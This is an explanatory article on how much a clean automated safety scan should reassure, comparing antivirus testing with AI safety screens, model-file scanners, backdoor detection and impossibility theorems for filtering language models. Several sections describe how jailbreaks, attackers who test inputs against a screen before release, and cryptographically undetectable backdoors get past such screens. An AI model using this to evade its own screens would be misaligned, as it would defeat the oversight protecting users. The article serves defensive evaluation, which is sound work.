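# How much a clean automated safety scan should reassure: the antivirus record and AI safety screens

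## Scanners, clean results and the two kinds of error

In an automated safety scan, software called a scanner, or screen, examines an item and labels it suspicious or clean. A clean result means the scanner reported nothing suspicious. Antivirus products have scanned files for malware (programs written to do harm) for about four decades. Companies that run AI chatbots now scan messages in a similar way, and sites that distribute AI models scan the model files.

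An accountant downloads a program that converts invoices, and the laptop's antivirus product reports nothing. A stranger sends a chatbot a question about chemistry, and the operator's safety screen lets it through. Either item may be harmless, or it may be harmful in a way the scanner missed, and the result would look the same. How much a clean result should reassure the accountant or the operator depends on how often the scanner misses harmful items and how common such items were to begin with. It also depends on whether the sender could try the item on the scanner beforehand and release it only if it passed, which is known as pre-testing.

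### How antivirus products decide

The basic method of antivirus software is to compare each file with a list of signatures, which are recorded characteristics of malware that somebody has already caught and analysed. In a 2013 guide, NIST, the US standards agency, judged this method highly effective against known malware but much less effective against malware tailored to a target. Signature lists also go out of date, and one vendor may have a new signature several hours before another, so a file that passes in the morning can fail in the afternoon without having changed.

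Other methods are meant to catch malware that is not yet on the list. Microsoft describes sixteen engines in Defender, its antivirus product. One applies heuristics, which are rules about features that a file shares with known malware. Another runs suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage, and passes the observed behaviour to a classifier. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, here harmful and harmless, using rules learned from examples rather than written by hand. Small classifiers on the user's computer return a verdict within milliseconds. For an unknown file, Defender sends a description, or the file itself, to Microsoft's cloud service, where larger models examine it and other engines look up the reputation of files and web addresses.

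Static analysis inspects a file without running it, and dynamic analysis runs the file and watches what it does. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues write in the 2020 conference paper *When Malware is Packin' Heat* that dynamic analysis gives a clearer picture of behaviour. But it takes a lot of computing power, and the test environment may not resemble the computer the malware was written for. A "clean" result can therefore mean either that nothing in the stored file looked bad enough to flag, or that the file did nothing bad enough to flag during the test run.

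The accountant could also get more opinions from a multi-engine service, which runs one file through many antivirus engines at once. The best known, VirusTotal, uses more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services, according to its *How it works*. The engines often disagree.

### Packers

A packer compresses or encrypts a program, then restores the program when it runs. The program behaves the same, but its stored form looks different, so a static scan may find little of the original to examine.

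Honest developers also use packers, to make files smaller, protect their intellectual property and prevent licence abuse. In three years of files from a commercial security vendor, Aghakhani and colleagues found packing in 75% of the malware and, in the peak period, in 50% of the benign files. They also cite an earlier study of 3 million web downloads, by Rahbarinia and colleagues, which found that 58% of malicious files and 54% of benign ones used known packers. Packing is therefore poor evidence of malice, and a scanner that treated it as proof would flag a large share of benign software. Avira, an antivirus maker, warns that harmless programs are prone to false alarms when they use the same compression and protection techniques as malware.

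Even recognising that a file is packed is hard. In *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools*, Zhong, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that tools built for this purpose recognised, on average, only 63.6% of packed programs. Repairing the detection rules raised that to at least 99.0%. The researchers treated successful unpacking as proof that a program was packed, so the figures probably describe packers that somebody already knows how to undo.

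### The AI counterparts

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, generates text in reply to text. Developers train such models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak can be reused and works on most or all harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on the screens that guard the Claude models, counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got the model to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

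Anthropic, which makes Claude, trained those screens on artificial examples it generated from written rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemicals. The first version had one classifier for incoming messages and another for replies. The newer version examines each reply together with the message that prompted it, because a reply can look innocent on its own.

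Other scanners examine the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways of tampering with one. An attacker can put ordinary malware into the model's files, or train a hidden behaviour into its weights, the large tables of numbers at its core. A hidden behaviour is called a backdoor if it appears only in response to a particular input, the trigger. NIST (2025) adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, since otherwise users would grow suspicious. Backdoors are hard to test for because a tester who does not know the trigger can try thousands of questions and get only normal answers.

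Microsoft's backdoor scanner searches for the trigger and returns a ranked list of candidates. It needs access to the model's files and works best on backdoors that produce one fixed response. Microsoft acknowledges that it may miss other types.

The screen for malicious code in model files is often antivirus software. Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, scans every file with the open-source antivirus ClamAV each time somebody uploads a change, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. The same page states that a file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so the lack of a warning does not mean the file passed. Many model files use pickle, a format that can run code as soon as someone loads the file, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* states that ClamAV does not cover attacks of this kind. The site added a second scan that lists the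 outside code each pickle file calls on and highlights anything suspicious. Hugging Face describes the result as "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgement to the user.

### Counting the errors

All these scanners can be wrong in two ways. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that a scanner labels clean. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it labels suspicious. The base rate is the share of harmful items among everything scanned, and it doesn't depend on the scanner. The counts below are invented.

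| | Labelled suspicious | Labelled clean | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful files | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless files | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All files | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The base rate is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The scanner misses 10 of the 100 harmful files, a miss rate of 10%, and raises a false alarm on 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, a rate of 2%. (The packing detectors that recognised 63.6% of packed programs had, in these terms, a miss rate of 36.4%.)

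A miss rate of 10% means that the scanner passes 10% of harmful files, not that 10% of the files it passes are harmful. That share also depends on how common harmful files are. In the table, 10 of the 9,712 files that pass are harmful, or about one in 970. If half of the 10,000 files were harmful, the same scanner would pass 500 harmful files and 4,900 harmless ones, so about one in eleven of the files that pass would be harmful. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, gives the general formula.

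False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. When a scanner blocks a harmless program, the user complains and the vendor can look at the file. A miss goes unnoticed, at least until the damage shows. Operators therefore tend to know much more about their false alarms than their misses, and the published figures on AI screens reflect this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version of Anthropic's screen, reports that the screen raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a refusal rate of 0.05% for the newer system, or one query in 2,000. Both figures come from real traffic, and they work as estimates of the false-alarm rate because nearly all of that traffic is harmless. The same traffic can't be used to estimate the miss rate, because nobody knows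 which of the conversations that passed were harmful. To measure misses, a tester needs items already known to be harmful.

### Why lowering one error raises the other

Many scanners compute a score for each item and flag whatever scores above a threshold. If every harmful item scored higher than every harmless one, a threshold set between the two groups would produce no errors. In practice the scores overlap, because some harmless programs look unusual and some malware looks ordinary.

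If the operator of the scanner in the table lowered the threshold, the scanner might catch 97 of the 100 harmful files instead of 90, but false alarms might rise from 198 to 990. Raising the threshold would reduce both numbers. Engineers plot the results at every threshold as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which NIST defines as the true-positive rate (the share of harmful items caught) against the false-positive rate. Changing the threshold moves a scanner along its curve, but improving the curve itself requires a better scanner or better information about each item.

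Microsoft's *Specify the cloud protection level* describes such a dial in Defender. The default level aims for strong detection without a greater risk of flagging legitimate files. The "high" levels detect more, but Microsoft warns that they can bring more false positives. The "zero tolerance" level blocks every unknown program, which stops new malware but also harmless new software, so few offices could work with it for long. The accountant's invoice program might therefore be clean at the default level and blocked at a higher one. A clean result means that the file fell below the scanner's threshold, and whoever set that threshold probably considered how many false alarms users would tolerate as well as their safety.

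Makers of AI screens also face pressure to avoid false positives. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes a model-file scanner that the security company JFrog designed to reduce them, because code inside model weights is not always malicious.

Anthropic's newer system eases the trade-off by scanning in two stages. The first stage uses little computing power to check the numbers that the model computes while it writes. It scans every exchange and sends whatever it flags to a slower, more accurate second stage. Anthropic explains that more false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads to a second look and not to a refusal, so the threshold for flagging can be low. The second stage can cancel a false alarm, but it can't catch what the first stage missed because it never receives the exchanges that the first stage passed.

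### Three questions for one result

People use clean results to decide whether an item is harmless, whether a scanner is good, and whether a system is safe to release, but each of these questions needs different evidence.

The accountant is asking about one file, the invoice program. The error rates and the base rate are a reasonable guide if that program is typical of the files the scanner handles, but a poor one if its author tested it against the scanner first. If an attacker releases only the files that pass, the scanner will miss every one of them, at least until its next update, whatever its average miss rate.

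A single clean result is very little evidence that a scanner is good, because a program that labelled everything clean would have given the accountant the same answer. Judging a scanner requires testing it on items with known labels, and the verdict applies only to the version and settings tested. VirusTotal notes that vendors very often configure their engines specially for its service, for example with stronger heuristics, so an engine there can flag a file that the same vendor's commercial product passes.

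Whether to release the chatbot is the broadest question, because its operator has to consider messages that nobody has sent yet and kinds of harm that the screen does not cover. A model file can pass a malware scan and still carry a backdoor in its weights, and a model with no backdoor can still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Microsoft recommends treating its own backdoor scanner as "a single component within broader defensive stacks", and acknowledges that no complex system can guarantee that every risk is eliminated.

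Evidence about whether to release a system more often comes from a red team, people or programs that attack the system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic reports that red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on its newer system over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Like a clean scan, this is a search that found almost nothing, and how much it should reassure depends on how good the red-teamers were and how far they could adapt their attacks to what the system did.

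## What probability and computer science say about a clean result

Before opening the invoice program, the accountant would like to know how likely it is to be harmful, given that it passed the scan. Write p for the base rate, b for the scanner's miss rate and a for its false-alarm rate. Harmful files make up a share p of everything scanned, and the scanner passes a share b of them, so the harmful files that pass come to pb of the total. Harmless files make up the other 1 − p, and the scanner passes a share 1 − a of those, which comes to (1 − p)(1 − a). Dividing the harmful files that pass by all the files that pass gives the chance that a clean file is harmful:

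pb / (pb + (1 − p)(1 − a))

Suppose 1% of incoming files are harmful, and the scanner misses 2% of harmful files and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million files, 10,000 are harmful, and the scanner passes 200 of them. It also passes 989,010 of the 990,000 harmless files. So 200 of the 989,210 files it passes are harmful, or about 1 in 4,950. Before the scan, the chance that a file was harmful was 1 in 100, so a clean result lowers that chance by a factor of about 50.

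Nearly all of that factor comes from the miss rate (1 divided by 0.02 is 50). The false-alarm rate hardly changes how much a clean result should reassure. Even if the scanner flagged 10% of harmless files, the chance that a file it passed was harmful would still be about 1 in 4,460.

The chance that a file is malware despite a clean scan depends heavily on the base rate of malware. Berlin and Saxe (2016) note in *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples* that the ratio of malware to harmless files on a given system is typically unclear in advance. With the same scanner, that chance is about 1 in 50,000 if the base rate is 0.1% and about 1 in 450 if it is 10%. An office worker who installs only well-known programs and a student who downloads cracked games can get the same clean result and face risks that differ a hundredfold.

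### When attackers test first

The calculation assumes that the scanner is equally likely to miss every harmful file. Criminals and states have both broken that assumption by testing their files against scanners before using them.

Let s be the share of arriving harmful files that attackers have pre-tested. All of these pass the scan. The scanner still misses a share b of the others, so its overall miss rate becomes s + (1 − s)b. The other numbers in the table are unchanged.

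| Harmful files pre-tested (s) | Overall miss rate | Harmful files that pass, per million scanned | Chance that a clean file is harmful |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 2% | 200 | 1 in 4,950 |
| 2% | 3.96% | 396 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 10% | 11.8% | 1,180 | 1 in 840 |
| 50% | 51% | 5,100 | 1 in 195 |
| 100% | 100% | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Even a little pre-testing by attackers sharply raises the chance that a file that a good scanner passes is harmful. If they pre-test only one harmful file in fifty, that chance doubles. If they pre-test all of them, it returns to the base rate of 1 in 100, so a clean result provides no information.

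Improving the scanner doesn't help much either. Without pre-testing, cutting the miss rate from 2% to 0.2% would improve the odds from 1 in 4,950 to about 1 in 49,500. With half the harmful files pre-tested, the same tenfold improvement moves them from 1 in 195 to 1 in 198. (This assumes that the attackers pre-test against the improved scanner too.)

A defender of antivirus software could reply that the scanner may have helped before any of these files arrived, because some attackers can't get their files past it and give up or never try. Suppose that 5% of files would be harmful without a scanner, and that four out of five harmful files never arrive because attackers couldn't make them pass. The base rate falls to about 1%. The accountant learns nothing from a clean result on any one file, since every harmful file that arrives has been built to pass. But the accountant is still much safer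 than on a network with no scanner.

Having to pass a scan can also limit an attacker. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, one of the first formal studies of the subject, Cohen (1984) pointed out that an attacker who knows a detector's threshold can write a virus that stays under it, but that a low enough threshold might still slow the virus down without interfering with legitimate work.

The reply is a good one, but clean results alone can't show how large the effect is. Measuring it would require comparing the accountant's computer with similar ones that have no scanner, or with the period before the scanner was installed. Even then, some deterred attackers may have moved on to computers without a scanner, which would lower p for the accountant but raise it for the owners of those computers.

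### What a test with no misses shows

If a scanner's true miss rate is b, the chance that it catches all n known harmful files in a test is (1 − b)^n, assuming the samples are independent. A scanner with a 2% miss rate would catch all of 100 samples about 13% of the time, so a perfect score on 100 samples doesn't rule out a miss rate of 2%.

The 95% upper limit on the miss rate b is the value at which a scanner would have a 5% chance of a perfect score on n samples, so (1 − b)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − b) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − b) is close to −b when b is small, b is about 3/n. If a scanner misses nothing in 100 samples, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 3%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 samples without a miss. The 95% means that if the true miss rate were above the limit, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the miss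 rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, which would also depend on what was known about the scanner before the test.

The 3/n rule holds only for independent draws from the population the tester wants to describe. If 1,000 samples are lightly altered copies of ten programs, and the scanner catches either all the copies of a program or none, the tester has in effect made ten draws, and the upper limit on the miss rate is about 26%, not 0.3%. A limit calculated from samples collected last year applies to last year's malware. An attacker who keeps revising a file until it passes is not making random draws, so a perfect score on a fixed collection puts no limit on how often such an attacker will succeed. The same conditions apply if n counts hours of red-teaming or a small set of scanned models.

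### How many samples an evaluation needs

Most tests do find some misses, and the tester then wants an estimate of the miss rate as well as an upper limit. Berlin and Saxe, who worked at the security company Invincea Labs, calculated how many samples a test needs for its estimate to be close to the true rate 95% of the time, treating each verdict as the flip of a weighted coin. They counted an estimate as close if it was within 50% of the true value for false-alarm rates, or within 1% for detection rates (one minus the miss rate).

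Antivirus false-alarm rates typically lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and Berlin and Saxe concluded that measuring them takes about a million harmless files. They put the number of malware samples needed at "tens of thousands" in their paper's abstract, about 10,000 in the main text and "thousands" in the conclusion. The number depends on how good the scanner is, which makes the variation less surprising. By the usual approximation, testing a scanner that catches half of all malware takes about 38,000 samples, and testing one that catches 95% takes about 2,000.

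That is probably precise enough for a buyer comparing detection rates, but it is coarse for a user interpreting a clean result. A scanner that catches 98% of malware, give or take one percentage point, could miss anywhere from 1% to 3%. In the earlier example, the chance that a file that scans clean is harmful would then be between 1 in 9,900 and 1 in 3,300. Measuring a 2% miss rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 19,000 samples.

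Small tests also tend to make a scanner look better than it is. Suppose a scanner flags 1 harmless file in 1,000. About nine out of ten tests on 100 harmless files would show no false alarms, and the tenth would show a rate at least ten times too high. The average over many such tests is correct, but any single test will probably show too low a rate. Berlin and Saxe found that tests with fewer than 1,000 malware samples tend to overstate the detection rate, and those with fewer than 100,000 harmless files tend to understate the false-alarm rate. They saw the effect in their own detector, which looked better on a smaller set of files than on a set of 1.3 million.

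The samples should also be new to the scanner. Berlin and Saxe cite evidence that large vendors can observe malware more than 100 days before it appears in VirusTotal's feed, so a scanner may already have a signature for a file that the tester thinks is new. They propose cutting the scanner off from updates for several months and then testing it on files that appeared in the meantime. The delay also gives the industry time to agree on which of those files are harmful.

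Last, Berlin and Saxe propose measuring error rates separately for each category of file, so that a buyer could weight the rates to match the mix of files on a particular network. A business network carries a narrower range of software than the same number of home computers, and probably less malware. Such a test would give the accountant a far better estimate of b. But if the samples come from general circulation, the estimate won't apply to a file that someone wrote to target this accountant and tested on this scanner.

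### No program detects every virus without error

Better scanners have lower error rates, but no scanner can get both error rates to zero for all possible programs. Cohen proved this for viruses, which he defined as programs that infect other programs with a copy of themselves, possibly an altered one. The argument is short:

1. Suppose that a perfect detector exists. It examines any program, always finishes, and always gives the right answer to the question of whether the program is a virus.
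2. Then someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the detector predicts.
3. If the detector labels this program a virus, the program infects nothing. It is not a virus, and the detector was wrong.
4. If the detector labels it harmless, the program infects other files. It is a virus, and the detector was wrong again.

So a perfect detector cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning no program solves it correctly for every input. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, reaches the same conclusion from Alan Turing's 1930s proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly any question about what a program will do. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review such results for malware analysis and list several other undecidable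 problems, including detecting that a program unpacks itself and detecting behaviour that appears only after a trigger.

The proof needs no unproved assumption, so neither faster computers nor better AI will overturn it. Evans explains that it shows only that every detector gets some input wrong, and that a detector could still be right nearly all the time. This is much less than the phrase "virus detection is impossible" suggests. The theorem doesn't establish how often a detector errs, which could be once in the whole history of computing or on every second file.

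The theorem also doesn't rule out a miss rate of zero, because a detector can catch every virus by flagging every program. It can also avoid all false alarms if it never flags anything. But no detector can avoid both kinds of error on all programs. Defender's "zero tolerance" setting is a step towards flagging everything.

The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle a detector could simulate a program until a state repeated, which would show that the program never stops. Evans notes that this is hopeless in practice, because even a tiny computer has far too many states.

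The theorem may not apply to a detector that watches a program as it runs, depending on what the detector has to do. Cohen thought it still applied. A compiler (a program that turns source code into a runnable program) can compile a new version of itself, which makes it a virus by Cohen's definition, and whether a particular run is an attack depends on the input. The detector would therefore have to judge the input by its appearance, which is undecidable. Evans is more hopeful, because a monitor that stops forbidden actions as they happen doesn't need to predict anything, and Evans sees no theoretical reason why it couldn't be perfect. But it is difficult to specify which actions to forbid. For example, a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages may be malware or an ad blocker that the user chose to install.

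Cohen concluded that any particular virus can be caught by some detector, but that no detector can catch every virus. The advantage therefore goes to whoever moves last, which is the attacker if they can test a virus against the detector before releasing it.

### Theorems about backdoors and AI screens

Researchers have since proved related results for AI systems. Most of these results rest on cryptographic assumptions, which are unproved but widely held beliefs that no efficient program can solve certain problems. "Efficient" here usually means that the program runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.

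In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether a bank could detect a backdoor in a loan classifier that it paid an outside company to train. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on its own loan applications, but a backdoor would let the company reverse any decision by slightly changing the application.

A bank that can only submit loan applications and look at the answers cannot tell whether the classifier contains a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that no efficient tester will find even one input on which it differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Software vendors use such signatures to prove that an update is theirs.

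A bank that can inspect everything, including the classifier's weights and training data, is in a better position, and the theorem for this case is narrower. It covers two training methods, random Fourier features, which is an older technique, and a simple neural network with one hidden layer. For random Fourier features, the proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard to solve. That problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the simple network, the proof assumes that nobody can efficiently find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. Neither proof covers large language models, and the researchers leave other popular training methods as an open question. They also note that a user might disable a backdoor without detecting it, or demand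 proof that the training was honest.

Glukhov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish screening a chatbot's reply by its form from screening it by its meaning. They argue that screening by meaning is impossible when the model is good at following instructions, and show that the problem can be undecidable. Their argument depends on the model's abilities, not on cryptography. Because a chatbot can write programs, a screen that had to decide without error whether each program was a virus would have to solve Cohen's problem.

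Glukhov and colleagues add that several permissible replies may together make up an impermissible one. Because the miss rate counts items one at a time, a screen can have a miss rate of zero and still let the harmful combination through. They conclude that developers should treat screening as a security problem and should not expect better detection models to solve it.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that have no access to a language model's internals. Its main theorem is about filters on incoming messages. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent messages, there exist a model and a source of harmful messages such that any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish the harmful messages from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to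 make but take a set amount of computing time to solve, however many computers work on them.

Two further theorems drop the limit on the filter's speed and cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret, the proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If the attacker knows only the model's public key, the proof needs public-key encryption.

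The theorem about outgoing replies also holds when the filter has more computing time than the model. Under the theorem, for every model there is another of similar speed whose harmful replies no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's replies. The proof again uses time-lock puzzles and defines harm by the verdict of an imaginary judge that neither the model nor the filter can consult. This definition fits some real cases better than others. Ball and colleagues mention a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a company away from certain clients, where the harm might appear only after someone carried out the plan. Instructions for making a weapon are usually easier to recognise as harmful.

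The researchers conclude from these results that filters outside the model cannot make it safe. The speed condition in the main theorem means that it does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model, but they reply that such a filter would need checking too, and that its owner might as well use it in place of the model. The condition about internals is a larger limitation. Anthropic's newer screen starts with the numbers that the model computes as it writes, so the theorem about external filters does not cover it.

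### Whether the assumptions survived 2026

AI systems produced several striking results in cryptography and complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. A theorem that rests on an assumption they refuted would lose its proof. The best known of these results is OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, needs time of at least 2^(cn) for n variables, where c is some fixed positive number.

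The new algorithm needs roughly 2 to the power of n log log n / √(log n) steps, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). That grows more slowly than the hypothesis allowed but still much faster than any polynomial. None of the theorems about backdoors and filters assumes the hypothesis, and those about efficient programs require only that some problems can't be solved in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that the algorithm will never beat the solvers already used in practice.

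A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would be far more serious. It would prove that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, and one-way functions, digital signatures and public-key encryption would fail. The question was still open in December 2026, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Proving that P and NP differ would not make encryption safe, because public-key encryption depends on a narrower question, such as whether factoring large numbers is hard (Recht, *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, 2026).

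Anthropic announced in November that an AI model had found a much faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. The algorithm attacks structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption faster. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reviewed the work in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and judged that other findings in the same work strengthen the case for the security of unstructured lattices. The first of the two full-access backdoor theorems still stands because it relies on Continuous Learning With Errors, which draws its support from unstructured lattices.

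The attack is also a long way from practical use. The panel estimated that using it against the smallest versions of the current US standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the speed-up appears only for lattices much larger than the ones in use. This is more reassuring for people with encrypted phones than for theorists, because the impossibility theorems describe what happens as problems grow. For those theorems, the distinction between structured and unstructured lattices matters more than the huge number of operations.

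Another set of discoveries is harder to assess because nobody has published it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The accompanying guidance does not say that any algorithm has been broken, and it suggests 3,072-bit RSA, a long-established form of public-key encryption, as a stopgap. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who makes an informed guess from the announcement's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might hold for now.

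If Valsorda is right, some signature and encryption schemes will have to be replaced, but the theorems require only that some secure scheme exists. Time-lock puzzles are more vulnerable because the original design relies on RSA numbers, and a fast way of factoring them would break it. Ball and colleagues note that quantum computers would break it too, and that cryptographers have recently built time-lock puzzles from a version of Learning With Errors, which may resist quantum attacks. Their detailed proof uses the RSA design, but they also discuss proving the main theorem from time-lock puzzles in general.

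The remaining assumption is that the planted clique problem is hard, and no result published in late 2026 appears to solve it efficiently. The assumptions therefore seem to hold for now, though the one about RSA is less certain than it was a year earlier. Breaking an assumption would remove one proof that certain backdoors or messages are undetectable, and might expose those built that way, but it would not lower scanners' miss rate for anything else.

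### From a theorem to a miss rate

These theorems show that undetectable harmful items can exist, but a miss rate is an average over the harmful items that actually arrive. If no efficient scanner can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, any efficient scanner must flag both at practically the same rate. A scanner that passes 99.9% of clean models will then pass about 99.9% of models with such a backdoor, so by the formula for pre-testing, a clean result leaves the chance of this kind of backdoor practically unchanged.

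If 10% of the harmful models that arrive are of this undetectable kind and the scanner misses 2% of the others, its overall miss rate is about 11.8%. With a base rate of 1%, about 1 in 840 models that scan clean is harmful. The result is the same as for 10% pre-testing, because in both cases a tenth of the harmful items pass almost regardless of how good the scanner is. If nobody builds an undetectable backdoor, the figure remains 1 in 4,950. The theorem holds whether or not attackers build such backdoors, so the user needs evidence about attackers to know which figure applies.

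Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way, but reply that security researchers have dismissed contrived flaws before. In 2016 attackers stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a weakness that had once seemed purely theoretical. The example is a fair reason not to assume that the undetectable share is zero and will stay zero. It doesn't help estimate that share, because nobody keeps a list of the theoretical flaws that attackers never used.

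## How much malware antivirus products miss

The examples so far used an invented miss rate of 2%. Measured rates range from zero to more than a third, and much of that spread comes from differences in how people measure. Testing laboratories install complete products on real computers, attack them with widespread malware, and report that most products stop about 99% of it or more. Academic researchers more often send newly found malware to a multi-engine service, where many engines fail to detect it, some of them for months. The accountant with the invoice program needs to know which of these measurements applies to a clean scan of that program.

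### Tests against live web pages

Between February and May 2026, the laboratory AV-Comparatives tested 20 consumer antivirus products by exposing a computer running each one to threats from the internet and checking whether each threat could alter the system (*Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026*, 2026). A forum thread that quotes the full report, *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), puts the number of threats at 400.

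AV-Comparatives evaluates tens of thousands of malicious web addresses a year and discards many of them, according to its *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026). Some lead to malware that is already in the test, some turn out to be harmless or borderline, and some disappear before the test ends. Others attack flaws that are already patched on the test computers, which run up-to-date versions of Windows 11 and other programs. The first two months yielded 200 cases, though the same page also gives 212. A product may use any of its features against these threats, including blocking the web address, flagging the downloaded file or stopping the program once it runs.

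Seven of the 20 products won the top award, which takes false alarms into account as well as protection. They came from Avast, AVG, Bitdefender, Kaspersky, Microsoft, Norton and TotalAV. AVG and Norton use Avast's engine, so the seven results are not fully independent.

AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026) covers 16 products and 200 web threats. Protection rates ranged from 95.5% to 100%, and false alarms from zero to 16. Bitdefender and Elastic missed no threats, most products missed one to four, and SenseOn missed nine. AV-Comparatives warns against comparing these results with its consumer series, because the samples, dates and settings differ. Vendors configured their own products for the business test, and some business products come with every protection feature switched off, so a company that keeps the default settings could have far less protection than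 these scores suggest.

Most of the differences in that table are small enough to be due to chance. If two equally good products missed three threats in total, the same product would miss all three a quarter of the time, so a buyer has little reason to prefer a score of 100% to one of 98.5%. SenseOn's nine misses are harder to attribute to chance, though its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. A product with a perfect score on 200 cases could still have a true miss rate of up to 1.5%, by the 3/n rule. Bitdefender, which had a perfect score on the web threats, missed 0.5% of the 1,000 malware files in a companion test.

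Elastic missed nothing in either test, but its vendor had set the malware threshold to "aggressive". The product raised between 31 and 65 false alarms on uncommon and non-business software, while Bitdefender raised five or fewer. A company that writes its own software might well prefer Bitdefender, even though it occasionally misses malware.

AV-Comparatives cautions that a score of 100% in its test means only that a product blocked all the widespread samples used. Widespread malware is the kind vendors have had the best chance of seeing.

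### Scanning a file and running it

A product can miss malware in a scan and still protect the computer by stopping the program after the user opens it. The web test counts this as a success, so the accountant needs a test that measures scans separately to learn how often they miss malware. The laboratory ran one in March 2026.

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) tested the same 20 consumer products against 10,000 malware samples. Each product scanned every file twice, once offline and once online. The laboratory then ran any samples the product had not detected, while online, so that the product could react to their behaviour. It recorded a miss if the product did not prevent or reverse all of the malware's changes within a set time. The table shows miss rates for six of the products, calculated from the laboratory's detection and protection rates.

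| Product | Missed by offline scan | Missed by online scan | Not stopped when run | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| F-Secure | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.02% | 19 |
| Kaspersky | 7.9% | 2.2% | 0.03% | 2 |
| McAfee | 13.9% | 0.8% | 0.03% | 14 |
| Microsoft | 10.8% | 1.9% | 0.07% | 3 |
| Panda | 43.9% | 11.8% | 0.83% | 54 |
| Trend Micro | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.91% | 8 |
| Average of all 20 | 8.8% | 3.2% | 0.21% | 14 |

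On average, about 880 of the 10,000 files passed the offline scan, 320 passed the online scan, and 21 infected the computer. The products are much better at protecting a computer than at recognising a file, since even the online scan missed about 15 times as many files as infected the computer.

The advertised figure is usually the last of these, but the accountant's clean result corresponds to one of the other two. If 1% of incoming files are harmful, a file that passes an average online scan still has about a 1 in 3,100 chance of being harmful. The chance that it infects the accountant's computer is only about 1 in 47,000, because the product can still block the file when it runs. If the accountant relies on the clean scan and forwards the file to a client who has no antivirus product, the client lacks that second check and faces the 1 in 3,100 risk. AV-Comparatives similarly notes that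 detecting malicious files before they run is still essential for anyone who wants to check a file before sending it on.

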